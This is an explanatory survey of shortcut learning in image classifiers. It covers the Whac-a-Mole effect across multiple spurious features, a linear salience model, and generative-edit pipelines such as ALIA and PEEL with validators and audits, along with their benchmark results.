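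A network trained in the ordinary way on rewritten CIFAR-10 images classified about 85% of normal test images correctly, compared with about 95% for a network trained on the originals. When small adversarial changes were added to the test images, the network trained on rewritten images still scored about 48%, while the other scored less than 5%. Both networks were trained the same way, so the difference must come from the training images. This is some of the clearest evidence that rewriting a training set can change which features a network uses, because the test images had not been rewritten.

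Another of their experiments used only non-robust features. They altered each image very slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a dog called "cat", for example. A new network trained on it still classified about 63% of normal test images correctly. The tiny alterations must therefore contain features that are useful in real images.

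A feature can be robust to small changes without being a core feature. Grass is robust because no tiny alteration turns a meadow into a beach, so the rewriting would keep it. The method removes only shortcuts that a person would not notice.

### When the most-used feature is the core one

The main objection to letting a network choose what to hide is that a good classifier relies most on features it ought to use, such as a dog's eyes and nose. Hiding them pushes the network towards weaker evidence, which may include the shortcut. Lin and colleagues' two causal models fit the same data, which implies that we cannot tell by examining the network, however thoroughly, whether it relies on the right features or on a shortcut.

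Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept that MaskTune hides the first clues "whether they are spurious or not", and argue that using more features is worthwhile either way. A network that recognizes cows only by their heads fails when a head is out of the frame. The short fine-tuning with small steps is meant to add features without losing the earlier ones. They also suggest keeping both networks, multiplying their probabilities, and having the system decline to answer when the product is too low. If one network relies on grass and the other on the animal, their predictions for a cow on a beach will differ, and the picture can go to a person. On CIFAR-10, when the system could decline about 5% of the images, it misclassified 6.5% of the rest, against 7.0% for the best competing method, but it had no advantage when 10% were declined.

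As a similar safeguard, the main network used with the lens usually trains on both altered and original images, and the final classifier receives its activations for both, so it can still use what the lens removes. To keep the comparison fair, Minderer and colleagues gave the baseline two copies of its own activations. Chen and colleagues keep the original images in the training set at full weight, and self-challenging mutes activations only during training.

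All these safeguards keep the hidden feature available, which helps if it is a core feature but not if it is a shortcut. As in the earlier example of colour and shape, a second feature corrects the shortcut's errors only when it grows strong enough to outweigh the shortcut. Differences between backgrounds remained after MaskTune, as would be expected if the network had gained some features but kept the shortcut.

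Tiwari and Shenoy instead set the sieve according to the error on held-out images, since they acknowledge that a simple feature may be the best one in a given dataset. This works if the held-out images include enough cases where the shortcut fails. If 95% of the held-out cows also stand on grass, a sieve that removes the grass will probably raise the error, and the procedure will select a setting that leaves it in. Someone therefore has to collect images of cows in other places, which provides the outside information that the method was supposed to do without.

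### An adversary that painted over the object

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested a more ambitious method related to the lens on classifiers trained with ordinary labels. An editing network tries to change the classifier's answer by recolouring parts of an image or blending in parts of another image. To stop the network from simply destroying the object, a second model, CLIP, checks each edit and accepts it if it still gives the correct label a probability of at least one half. Other loss terms reward edits that differ from earlier ones and penalise edits that are large or look unlike real photographs. The classifier then trains on the accepted edits, and a new editing network looks for something else to change.

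One test used small photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. The editing network replaced 70% to 99% of each picture with stripes and a green texture that were almost the same for every image. No cat or dog was left, but CLIP gave the correct label a probability of 0.53 to 0.60 for most of these pictures, just enough to pass. Of all the candidate edits that altered the animal, 79% passed the CLIP check, compared with 92% in a similar test with birds.

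The table gives worst-group accuracy for the classifiers, with the standard deviation over three to five runs.

| Images | Ordinary training (%) | With the learned adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs with four shortcuts | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Birds with a background and a watermark | 66.5 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 4.0 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 ± 1.4 | 74.2 ± 1.2 |
| Blond or dark hair | 44.8 ± 3.0 | 48.7 ± 1.8 |
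| Cars with a background and a second object | 20.0 ± 1.3 | 24.0 ± 7.9 |

Alavi concludes that the adversary never improved on ordinary training by more than the variation between runs. A repaired version, which had a stricter validator and could not paint new pixels, reached 28.3 ± 4.9% on the cars. With three runs each, that could be a small real gain, but it is far below the 94% achieved by exactly replacing the background and the second object. The adversary was a baseline for Alavi's own method, so a team focused on it might have made it work better.

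Alavi also ran the test with a perfect validator, which used the animal's known position to reject every edit that altered the animal. The original editing network then found almost no edits that passed, so a better validator would not have been enough. The network never learned to swap the background behind a bird, although doing so would have changed many of the classifier's answers. The background fills about three quarters of the picture, so the penalty on large edits cancelled most of the reward for swapping it, but removing that penalty did not help.

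The variant closest to Minderer and colleagues' lens could change each pixel only slightly. It was the only one that found clean edits of two shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures, the tint and the grating. Both are faint enough to remove within that limit. The search stopped after this first success, leaving the patch and the border in place, and worst-group accuracy stayed at zero.

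## When the images contain several shortcuts

In Alavi's test with cats and dogs, removing two of the four shortcuts did not help the worst group. Benchmarks with a single known shortcut, such as Waterbirds, cannot show this problem. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built test sets with several shortcuts. They found that methods that improved a network's accuracy on images where one shortcut misleads often reduced its accuracy on images where another does. They named this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

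### Cars in town and country

In Li and colleagues' UrbanCars benchmark, a classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each car is pasted into the centre of a town or country scene, with a second object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background matches the car in 95% of the training images, and so does the second object, independently of the background. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of 8,000.

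The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on test images mixed in the same proportions, followed by the change in percentage points when one or both shortcuts point to the wrong class. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group of training images with the highest loss, so someone has to label the groups. The last row is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
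|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When GroupDRO was given labels for one shortcut, it nearly closed the gap for that shortcut but more than doubled the gap for the other. The gap for images where both shortcuts are misleading still shrank, so the network improved in the worst case. CutMix also widened the gap for the unlabeled shortcut, possibly because a pasted rectangle often hides the small object but rarely the whole background.

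Methods that infer the shortcut from a partly trained network have another problem, because the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the second object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL uses such a network to guess which images contradict the network's shortcut. When the network had trained for one pass, EIIL reduced the background gap to 4.2 points, but the object gap rose to 24.7. After two passes, the object gap was 6.8 points and the background gap was 21.5.

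Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and found the same trade-off between shortcuts. A related method, Just Train Twice, reduced the background gap from 8.3 to 1.2 points but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 71.2%.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a translucent Chinese watermark across the centre, probably because they come from the websites of carton factories. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP's accuracy on cartons also rose, by 12 to 16 points, although it had not trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a large collection of web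 images used to train some versions of CLIP.

They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images altered to counter one shortcut at a time. The table gives four measures of reliance in percentage points, and lower is better in every column.

| Altered in training | Loss when watermark added | Gain on cartons when watermark added | Loss on stylised images | Loss when background is random |
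|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, one last layer | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Li and colleagues interpret the second, third and fourth rows as the Whac-a-Mole effect. They point out that repainting the texture leaves the watermark visible or makes it stand out more. But the increases are small. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to three images, and most of the other increases are half a point or less. The evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

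Li and colleagues introduced the Last Layer Ensemble because the alterations can interfere with one another. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration, on top of shared features. Another small classifier predicts which alteration an image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. A single layer trained on all three alterations still outperformed ordinary training on every measure in the table, and it nearly matched the ensemble for the watermark. Much of the benefit therefore came from covering all the shortcuts, which requires knowing what they are.

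### Adding up the evidence

Alavi explains the effect with a linear model. Each image has one core feature and several shortcuts, and each of these independently either agrees or disagrees with the label. If a feature agrees with a probability of u in the training data, its salience is the log-odds

$$s=\log\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

Logistic regression with unlimited data gives each feature an influence on the score equal to its salience. A core feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time has a salience of 1.39, and shortcuts that agree 95% and 90% of the time have saliences of 2.94 and 2.20.

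A flip group contains the images in which a given set of shortcuts points to the wrong label and the core points to the right one. Its margin is the salience of the core, plus the saliences of the shortcuts that agree with the label, minus the saliences of those that disagree. The classifier is right when the margin is positive. An edit that makes a shortcut random in every training image removes that shortcut's salience from the sum. The table shows these calculations for the two shortcuts above.

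| Shortcuts removed | Neither misleads | Only the first misleads | Only the second misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 0.64 | 2.13 | −3.76 |
| First | 3.58 | 3.58 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Second | 4.33 | −1.56 | 4.33 | −1.56 |
| Both | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Before any edit, the classifier is right on the group where only the second shortcut misleads, because the core feature and the first shortcut together outweigh it. Removing the first shortcut lowers this group's margin from 2.13 to −0.81, so the classifier gets it wrong. In general, removing a shortcut of salience s makes the classifier fail on a group it previously got right exactly when the shortcut agreed with the label there and the group's margin was positive but no larger than s.

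The second shortcut has a salience of 2.20 both before and after the edit, so the classifier relies on it no more than before, but makes more errors on images where that shortcut misleads. The gaps that Li and colleagues measured would widen whether or not a network came to rely more on the other shortcut, so they can't show whether its reliance grew.

The images where every remaining shortcut misleads always have the lowest margin. Removing a shortcut raises that margin, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall in this model. It may not rise either, and in the example it stays at zero until both shortcuts are removed.

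All this assumes that every training image is edited. If the edit randomises the first shortcut in only half of them, the shortcut still agrees with the label 72.5% of the time and keeps a salience of 0.97. The margin where only the second shortcut misleads is then 0.16, so the classifier still gets those images right. Where both mislead, the margin is −1.78, compared with −0.81 when every image is edited. Mixing in original images weakens the Whac-a-Mole effect but also reduces the gain in the worst case.

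### Tests on trained networks

To test the model on photographs, Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes, as in Waterbirds, and added a translucent watermark as a second shortcut. The background matched the label 95% of the time, and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. Assembling the images from separate parts let Alavi replace either shortcut without changing the bird.

Replacing the background at random lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misleads. Randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background misleads. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after removing the background, 85.8% after removing the watermark and 98.2% after removing both. In the linear model, removing the background gives the same margin to images where only the watermark misleads and images where both do, which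 fits well with the network's accuracies of 93.5% and 93.4% on these two groups.

The losses are modest because real photographs differ in how clearly they show the bird, so only the images in a group that are close to the decision boundary change predicted class. In the linear model, every image in a group has the same margin, so the model classifies all of them correctly or all of them incorrectly.

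A harder test used the small photographs of cats and dogs with the patch, tint, border and grating. Alavi trained networks with each of the 16 possible combinations of shortcuts removed and tested them on all 16 flip groups. Of the 512 changes from removing one more shortcut, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the predicted direction. When the newly removed shortcut had indicated the right label and a remaining one indicated the wrong label, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 0.0% with no shortcuts removed to 70.9% with all four removed.

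The one prediction that failed was that removing a helpful shortcut would do no harm once a group's misleading shortcuts were gone, since the core would then be enough. These groups lost 8.5 points, mostly when the last shortcut was removed. Some of the animals are hard to recognise, and a helpful shortcut had been offsetting the network's mistakes about them.

### Which shortcuts to remove

Full coverage is not always necessary. In the linear model, the classifier is right in every flip group as soon as the core outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together,

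$$s_{\text{core}}>\sum_{\text{remaining}}s_j .$$

Removing shortcuts in order of salience, largest first, until this condition holds requires the fewest removals. In one of Alavi's examples, the core has a salience of 1.39 and the three shortcuts agree with the label 95%, 88% and 60% of the time, which gives them saliences of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. Removing the first two is enough. Both shortcuts in the table above must be removed, because even the weaker one is more salient than the core.

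A practitioner can estimate the salience of a suspected shortcut by changing it and measuring how much the score moves. Counting how often the answer changes is less reliable because the remaining features can keep the answer right, as with the cow's outline and the grass. In the table, reversing either shortcut alone leaves the answer unchanged, but reversing both would change it.

Alavi added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog images, making eight in total. In three of five runs, a test that altered one shortcut at a time and counted how often the classifier's answer changed found none of them, because the other seven kept the answer the same. A test that measured the change in the classifier's score found all eight.

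With the same images, training networks on edits that removed four of the shortcuts gave them no general resistance to shortcuts. Accuracy on images where only the other four were misleading fell by 42.4 points on average. Of the 15 groups of such images, 11 had significantly worse accuracy and none improved.

### The price of an imperfect core

Removing shortcuts also lowers accuracy on ordinary images when the core feature is not perfectly reliable. With both shortcuts in place, the classifier in the worked example picks the label that at least two of its three features support, and it is right on 96.7% of images like those in training. With the first shortcut removed, the second outweighs the core feature and accuracy falls to 90%. With both removed, it falls to 80%, the reliability of the core feature. The same loss appears with the cats and dogs, where the ordinary network scored 99.2%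 on test images with the same shortcuts, but the animals alone support an accuracy of only about 73%.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcuts will cause errors in use. Someone who sorts photographs from the same source for years may prefer the 96.7%.

Two well-known reasons for such losses are an unreliable core and damage to the core during removal. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removal can lower accuracy even when neither is present. In its simplest example, the number to predict is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the core features, so the core determines y exactly. The shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2.

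Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does for a linear model whose weights start at zero. Without the shortcut, that solution gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, because z₂ never varied in training. With the shortcut, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Since s contains αz₂, the model gives z₂ an effective weight of α. The true weight is 2, so the shortcut reduces the error for any α between 0 and 4, and removes it for α = 2. The shortcut helps because it carries information about z₂, a part of the core that the training data did not cover.

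With two shortcuts, removing one can make a model rely more on the other. In Khani and Liang's example, the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the shortcuts are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. In the one training example, z₁, s₁ and s₂ are all 1, the other core features are 0 and y is 2. The smallest weights that fit this example are 2/3 for each of z₁, s₁ and s₂. Without s₂, the weights of z₁ and s₁ rise to 1 each, because those two weights alone must now add up to 2. This actual increase in reliance is the stronger form of the Whac-a-Mole effect, and it does not occur in Alavi's model with unlimited data.

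Khani and Liang looked for both effects in small networks trained on 1,000 celebrity photographs to recognise lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut. They gave the network a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings, then removed that input. Average accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both.

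In another comparison, the network also received the person's hair colour. Removing that input only slightly increased the harm a false earring input could do, from a loss of 15.4 points to 16.8. The earrings remained visible in the photographs throughout, so these experiments are only a rough guide to what happens when someone edits the images.

More training data reduces the first problem, since it leaves fewer parts of the core uncovered. When Khani and Liang trained networks on pairs of digits, the accuracy gap between the networks with and without the shortcut narrowed as the number of examples grew. Unlabelled images can also help. Khani and Liang used the network that had the shortcut to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without the shortcut on those labels. This recovered most of the lost average accuracy, which reached 83.2% for detecting lipstick, while accuracy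 for people with earrings but no lipstick stayed at 58.7%.

### What the linear model leaves out

In Alavi's logistic model, the core has a salience of 1.39 whichever shortcuts are present, so removing a shortcut cannot make the classifier learn the core any better. Real networks differ in whether they have learned the core before the edits. For the birds, Alavi's network had already trained on ImageNet, and retraining only its last layer on edited images raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For the cats and dogs, the network had started from random weights, and retraining only its last layer reached 19.0%, compared with about 71% for the whole network. Most of the improvement for the cats and dogs therefore required features that the ordinary network had not learned, and the logistic model does not cover how a network learns them.

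Log-odds also don't account for how easy a feature is to extract. By the formula, the background behind the birds should count 1.3 times as much as the watermark, but in the trained network it counted 1.7 times as much. Hermann and colleagues' work on availability would suggest such a difference. Alavi has a second version of the model for training data in which every uncovered feature always agrees with the label. In that version, a feature's salience is the square of its size, and the same addition and subtraction apply. Neither version combines reliability with size.

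The model also treats the shortcuts as independent, which they were by design in Alavi's images. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers with several shortcuts, suggests that a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves such interactions to future work. If shortcuts interact in this way, their separate saliences will not add up to the margin. For the cats and dogs, adding up the effects of single shortcuts on each image predicted the accuracy of the other groups almost perfectly, but those four shortcuts were unrelated, whereas grass, sunlight and a fence often appear together in photographs of cows.

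Finally, an edit in the model deletes one shortcut and changes nothing else. Real edits can make another shortcut more conspicuous, as repainting may do to the watermark, or create a new one, as stylised training did for the frequencies of Siamese cats. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones, and that the usual tests do not check for this because they cover only the known ones. Alavi could measure the 42-point loss only because Alavi had added the other four shortcuts.

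## Edits made and checked by other models

Alavi could replace the background behind a bird without changing the bird because the test images came in separate layers. An ordinary photograph has no layers, so moving a cow to a beach usually takes one model to find the cow, another to paint the beach and a third to check that the result still shows a cow. Any of the three can make mistakes, and some of those mistakes end up in the training set.

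### How a generative model edits a photograph

Many image-editing programs use a diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it with the help of the caption. To create a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. To edit a photograph of a cow in a meadow, the program adds a limited amount of noise and has the model remove it under a new caption, such as "a cow on a beach". The picture barely changes if the program adds little noise, but adding enough to make the meadow disappear may also turn the cow into a different animal.

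In inpainting, a segmentation model masks the cow's pixels, and the diffusion model repaints only the rest. InstructPix2Pix follows an instruction such as "put the cow on a beach". It was trained on pairs of pictures taken before and after an edit, and it uses no mask, so it can also repaint the cow.

A validator, often a vision-language model, then accepts or rejects each result. Such a model can answer questions about a picture, such as whether the main object is still the same and whether the requested change took place.

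Good edits can still create a shortcut if they all come from one class. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) studied a version of CLIP that labels household objects "iPod" when they carry a piece of paper with that word on it. Fine-tuning on one edited image corrected many of these errors, but it could also make the model associate the word "iPod" with the class of that image. For larger tests, they used a segmentation model to find a concept such as "road" in images and repainted it, for example as snow. The edited training images in each test again came from a single class, and fine-tuning on them often caused more errors than it fixed.

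### Recombining shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, avoided this by drawing each feature's class at random. They trained three generators, one for an object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. The shape generator produces a mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. A fixed formula combines it with the texture f and the background b:

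$$x=m\odot f+(1-m)\odot b.$$

During training, the three generators all receive the same class. Afterwards, each receives a separate random class, so one image may have the shape of a cow, the texture of a zebra and the background of a ship. Texture and background then carry no information about the shape's class. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a classifier trained on these images to predict the class of each component can learn to recognise shape while ignoring texture and background.

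The method requires someone to decide in advance that images consist of these three parts, so a watermark or a second object has no generator of its own. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) makes this objection and adds that training a separate generator for every feature would take too much computing. The generators also create whole new images, which may look less like the training photographs than edited copies would.

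### Edits suggested by the training images

*Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALIA, a method that edits training photographs using settings drawn from their captions. A captioning model describes every training image. GPT-4 then summarises 200 of the captions as fewer than ten descriptions of settings that do not mention the class, such as "near a large body of water in the middle of a field". Finally, Stable Diffusion or InstructPix2Pix edits the training images to place their subjects in these settings.

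Two filters check the results. CLIP rejects images that no longer look like, say, a photograph of a bird. The second filter uses a classifier trained on the original images. If ŷ is its answer for the edited image x′, ALIA discards the image when

$$p(\hat y\mid x')\ge t_{\hat y},$$

where t is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct label on training images of that class. A confident correct answer suggests that the edit changed too little, and a confident wrong answer suggests that it damaged the object.

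Dunlap and colleagues tested the parts of the method on camera-trap photographs from new locations, on 200 bird species, and on a version of Waterbirds whose training images contained no exceptions to the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Hand-written prompt | Settings from captions | Settings and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 79.9 | 82.6 | 84.9 |
| Bird species | 71.0 | 71.3 | 72.7 |
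| Waterbirds | 63.6 | 70.2 | 71.4 |

On the camera-trap images, ALIA improved on ordinary training by 17% and did better than adding the same number of real photographs from other new locations. ALIA had an advantage in this comparison because its settings came from empty photographs of the test locations. Replacing Stable Diffusion's ordinary editing with InstructPix2Pix lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 76.2%. For the bird species, a standard random augmentation did better than ALIA. This comparison changed when Dunlap and colleagues repeated the experiments after someone else pointed out a bug in how their code saved trained networks.

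Like Chen and colleagues' check on images with blurred regions, the second filter tends to reject the most useful edits when the classifier relies on a shortcut. Such a classifier will confidently label a landbird on a lake "waterbird", and the filter will discard the image as damaged. On Waterbirds, the two filters together added 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

### The PEEL loop

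ALIA chooses its edits without testing which of them would help the network. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises this and describes a method that refines its prompts using feedback from the network. Alavi's procedure, PEEL (propose, edit, evaluate, learn), also tests the network before choosing, and checks the validator as well:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and list candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
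2. Apply each edit to held-out images and keep the results that the validator accepts.
3. Measure how far each edit moves the network's score, on average and in either direction. Keep the edits that move it significantly more than changes that should not matter, such as mirroring the image.
4. Audit 50 accepted examples of each remaining edit. Drop the edit if a statistical upper bound on its share of bad examples exceeds 15%.
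5. Retrain on images altered by the surviving edits, with an extra loss term that penalises different answers to an image and its altered copy.
6. Repeat with the new network until no further edit passes step 3.

Step 3 cannot separate shortcuts from core features. To show this, Alavi added a deliberately bad edit to the candidates in the test with birds and watermarks. It pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. This edit changed the score a lot, as it should for any network that uses the bird. The auditor judged all 50 examples bad, so the edit was dropped. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%. The audit therefore supplies the outside knowledge that Lin and colleagues proved necessary, as long as the auditor can tell whether the bird has changed.

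The procedure measures the score because counting changed answers misses shortcuts when the classifier can rely on others instead. This happened with the cat and dog images that had eight shortcuts, where altering any one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the answers.

### Proposals from the network's own mistakes

In the basic procedure, a person still has to write the list of candidates. An extended version, MD-PEEL, derives them from the network's mistakes. For each class, it collects up to 200 held-out images that the network misclassified or barely got right, and the 500 training images that the network classified correctly with the largest margin. A vision-language model captions both sets, and CLIP scores how well various concepts match the images. A language model turns the differences between the sets into hypotheses and discards those about the object itself.

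On Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult landbirds appeared against water, compared with none of the easy ones. The hypotheses included "a seaside setting" for the difficult landbirds and "bamboo" for the easy ones. MD-PEEL tests each hypothesis with a pair of edits. Removing bamboo from the easy images should lower the "landbird" score, and adding bamboo to the difficult ones should raise it.

MD-PEEL needs no group labels, but it benefits from held-out images that contradict the shortcut. In the UrbanCars validation set, every combination of car, background and second object is equally common, so the shortcuts are clear from the classifier's mistakes. The birds with watermarks were a harder test, because only about six images per class were misclassified. MD-PEEL still found both shortcuts in all five runs, though in one run it found the watermark only after removing the background.

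### Placebo edits

Choosing images by their scores biases the results. The easy images have unusually high scores, so almost any large edit will lower them, and the difficult images have unusually low scores, which a large edit will tend to raise. Alavi first compared the proposed edits with changes in brightness and blur so slight that even an irrelevant change of background can look important beside them.

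A placebo edit makes the same kind of change as the real edit without altering the suspected feature. For example, it replaces one forest with another, or moves a watermark instead of removing it. In one Waterbirds run, changing the type of background in the easy images lowered the score by 8.65 on average, while the placebo lowered it by 1.87. Under the original rule, 10 of 30 placebo edits were counted as shortcuts.

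Alavi then also required each edit to beat a placebo. To check the new rule, Alavi tested a second set of 64 placebos as if they were real edits. None passed, compared with 14 under the old rule, and all 34 real edits from the first round still passed. The old rule had also flagged 9 of 28 edits again after retraining had covered them, while the new rule flagged none. Alavi added the placebo requirement after seeing the results, but it did not change the final choice of edits in any of the 11 runs.

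In the first round, the test rejected none of the 89 proposals it could check. A language model had already done the useful selection by matching each proposal to an available edit and setting aside those without a match.

### False accepts

A false accept is an edited image that passes the validator even though the edit changed what the label depends on. For example, an editor may turn a cow into a horse while painting the beach, and the validator may accept the image with the label "cow". Such images make the core feature a less reliable guide to the label.

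The linear model of the previous section gives a limit on how many false accepts training can tolerate. Suppose the core agrees with the label with probability p, and a share δ of the edits reverse it. It then agrees with probability

$$p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta=p-\delta(2p-1).$$

If one shortcut remains uncovered and agrees with the label with probability ρ, the core must stay more reliable than ρ for the classifier to be right in every flip group. The share of false accepts must therefore satisfy

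$$\delta<\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}.$$

If the core feature is 95% predictive and an uncovered shortcut is 80% predictive, the limit on bad edits is (0.95 − 0.80)/0.90, or about 17%. When several shortcuts remain uncovered, 1/(1 + e^(−R)) replaces ρ (0.80 in this example), where R is the sum of their saliences. Covering every shortcut reduces R to 0 and raises the limit to 50%, so better coverage allows a larger share of bad edits.

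Trained networks can tolerate far fewer bad edits than the formula predicts. In the test with birds and watermarks, Alavi covered only the background and made 5% of the edits bad by swapping the bird. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The formula had put the limit for bad edits at 10%, because the watermark agrees with the label 90% of the time and the bird is almost perfectly reliable.

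Class imbalance explains part of the gap. Only 21% of the birds belong to the rarer class, so the classifier starts with a bias toward the other one. In the linear model, this bias lowers the rarer class's margin by log(0.79/0.21), or about 1.3, which has the same effect as adding 1.3 to R. The limit for the bird images then falls from 10% to 3%, so 5% is over the limit. In the worked example, the same imbalance would lower the limit from 17% to about 1.4%. Alavi derived this correction after the original prediction had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

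The extra loss term in step 5 does further harm. It rewards the network for giving the same answer before and after an edit, so when the edit has swapped the bird, it trains the network to ignore birds. With 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it. On the images of cats and dogs, with all four shortcuts covered, accuracy declined gradually from 73.3% with no bad edits to 54.7% with 30%, without the sharp limit found in the linear model.

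A single bad edit can ruin worst-group accuracy when a shortcut that the edits don't cover always agrees with the label. For example, an edited picture might show a waterbird but have the label "landbird" and the watermark that every landbird has. To fit this picture, a classifier that ignores the background must give the watermark more weight than the bird. In a simulation of the linear model with 1,000 examples, one wrongly accepted edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights prevented this. In theory, one genuine exception to the shortcut also stops the classifier from ignoring the core feature entirely.

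The validator may also rely on the shortcut. CLIP, used as a classifier without further training, reached a worst-group accuracy of only 71.0% on Waterbirds. A validator with this weakness will reject some good pictures of landbirds on water, which are the most useful ones for training the network.

### Exact and generated edits

Alavi tested MD-PEEL with two kinds of edit. Exact edits reuse the operations that built the benchmark images, such as swapping the background layer, and a language model only has to pick the right one from a short list. Generated edits come from inpainting and InstructPix2Pix. With InstructPix2Pix, the original object is pasted back after the edit.

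The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Spawrious contains images of four dog breeds in places that change between training and testing. Each breed has one usual place in the one-to-one version and two in the many-to-many version. The last column gives the best result among methods that use group labels. In most rows, that method is deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from each group.

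| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits | Best with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 80.0 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| Birds with a watermark | 66.5 | 78.9 | 98.0 | 89.6 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 | 86.9 |
| Blond or dark hair | 44.8 | 42.8 | not available | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1 | 73.2 | not available | 80.1 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | 46.5 | not available | 44.1 |

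Exact edits beat every method that uses group labels, but making them requires knowing how the images were put together. Generated edits improved on ordinary training in five of the six rows and beat the group-label methods in only one. They also did worse than ShortcutProbe, which edits no images and uses no group labels, on Waterbirds (85.6%), UrbanCars (88.5%) and hair colour (82.4%).

These figures come from one recent preprint by a single author, who used AI tools for much of the theory, code and analysis. Every audit was automatic. The author ran the competing methods without searching for their best settings, and at least one, Just Train Twice, scored 80.6% on Waterbirds, below its published 86.7%.

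Damage to the object explains little of the shortfall. In a pilot test without object protection, InstructPix2Pix altered the object in 75% to 81% of its edits, and many of these passed the vision-language validator. On UrbanCars, 81% of the accepted edits had altered the car. After Alavi protected the object, only one of about 6,900 accepted test edits on the bird and car images altered it.

The larger problem was edits that did not make the intended change. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true type of background. These figures are a lower bound on success, because some edits, such as adding a sailboat, had another aim. In the pilot on Waterbirds, the validator confirmed the requested change in 92.5% of the inpainted images, but only 53% of the accepted ones had the right background. When an edit fails, the original background remains, so relying on it still helps the network,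 as it does when original images are mixed in.

Success also depended on the kind of shortcut. No editor could reliably add or remove the watermark. On UrbanCars, repainting the background often removed or replaced the second object as well. In the first run, this reduced the accuracy gap for that object to 2.8 points, while the gap for the background remained at 12.1. Results on UrbanCars also ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% because the proposed edits differed from run to run.

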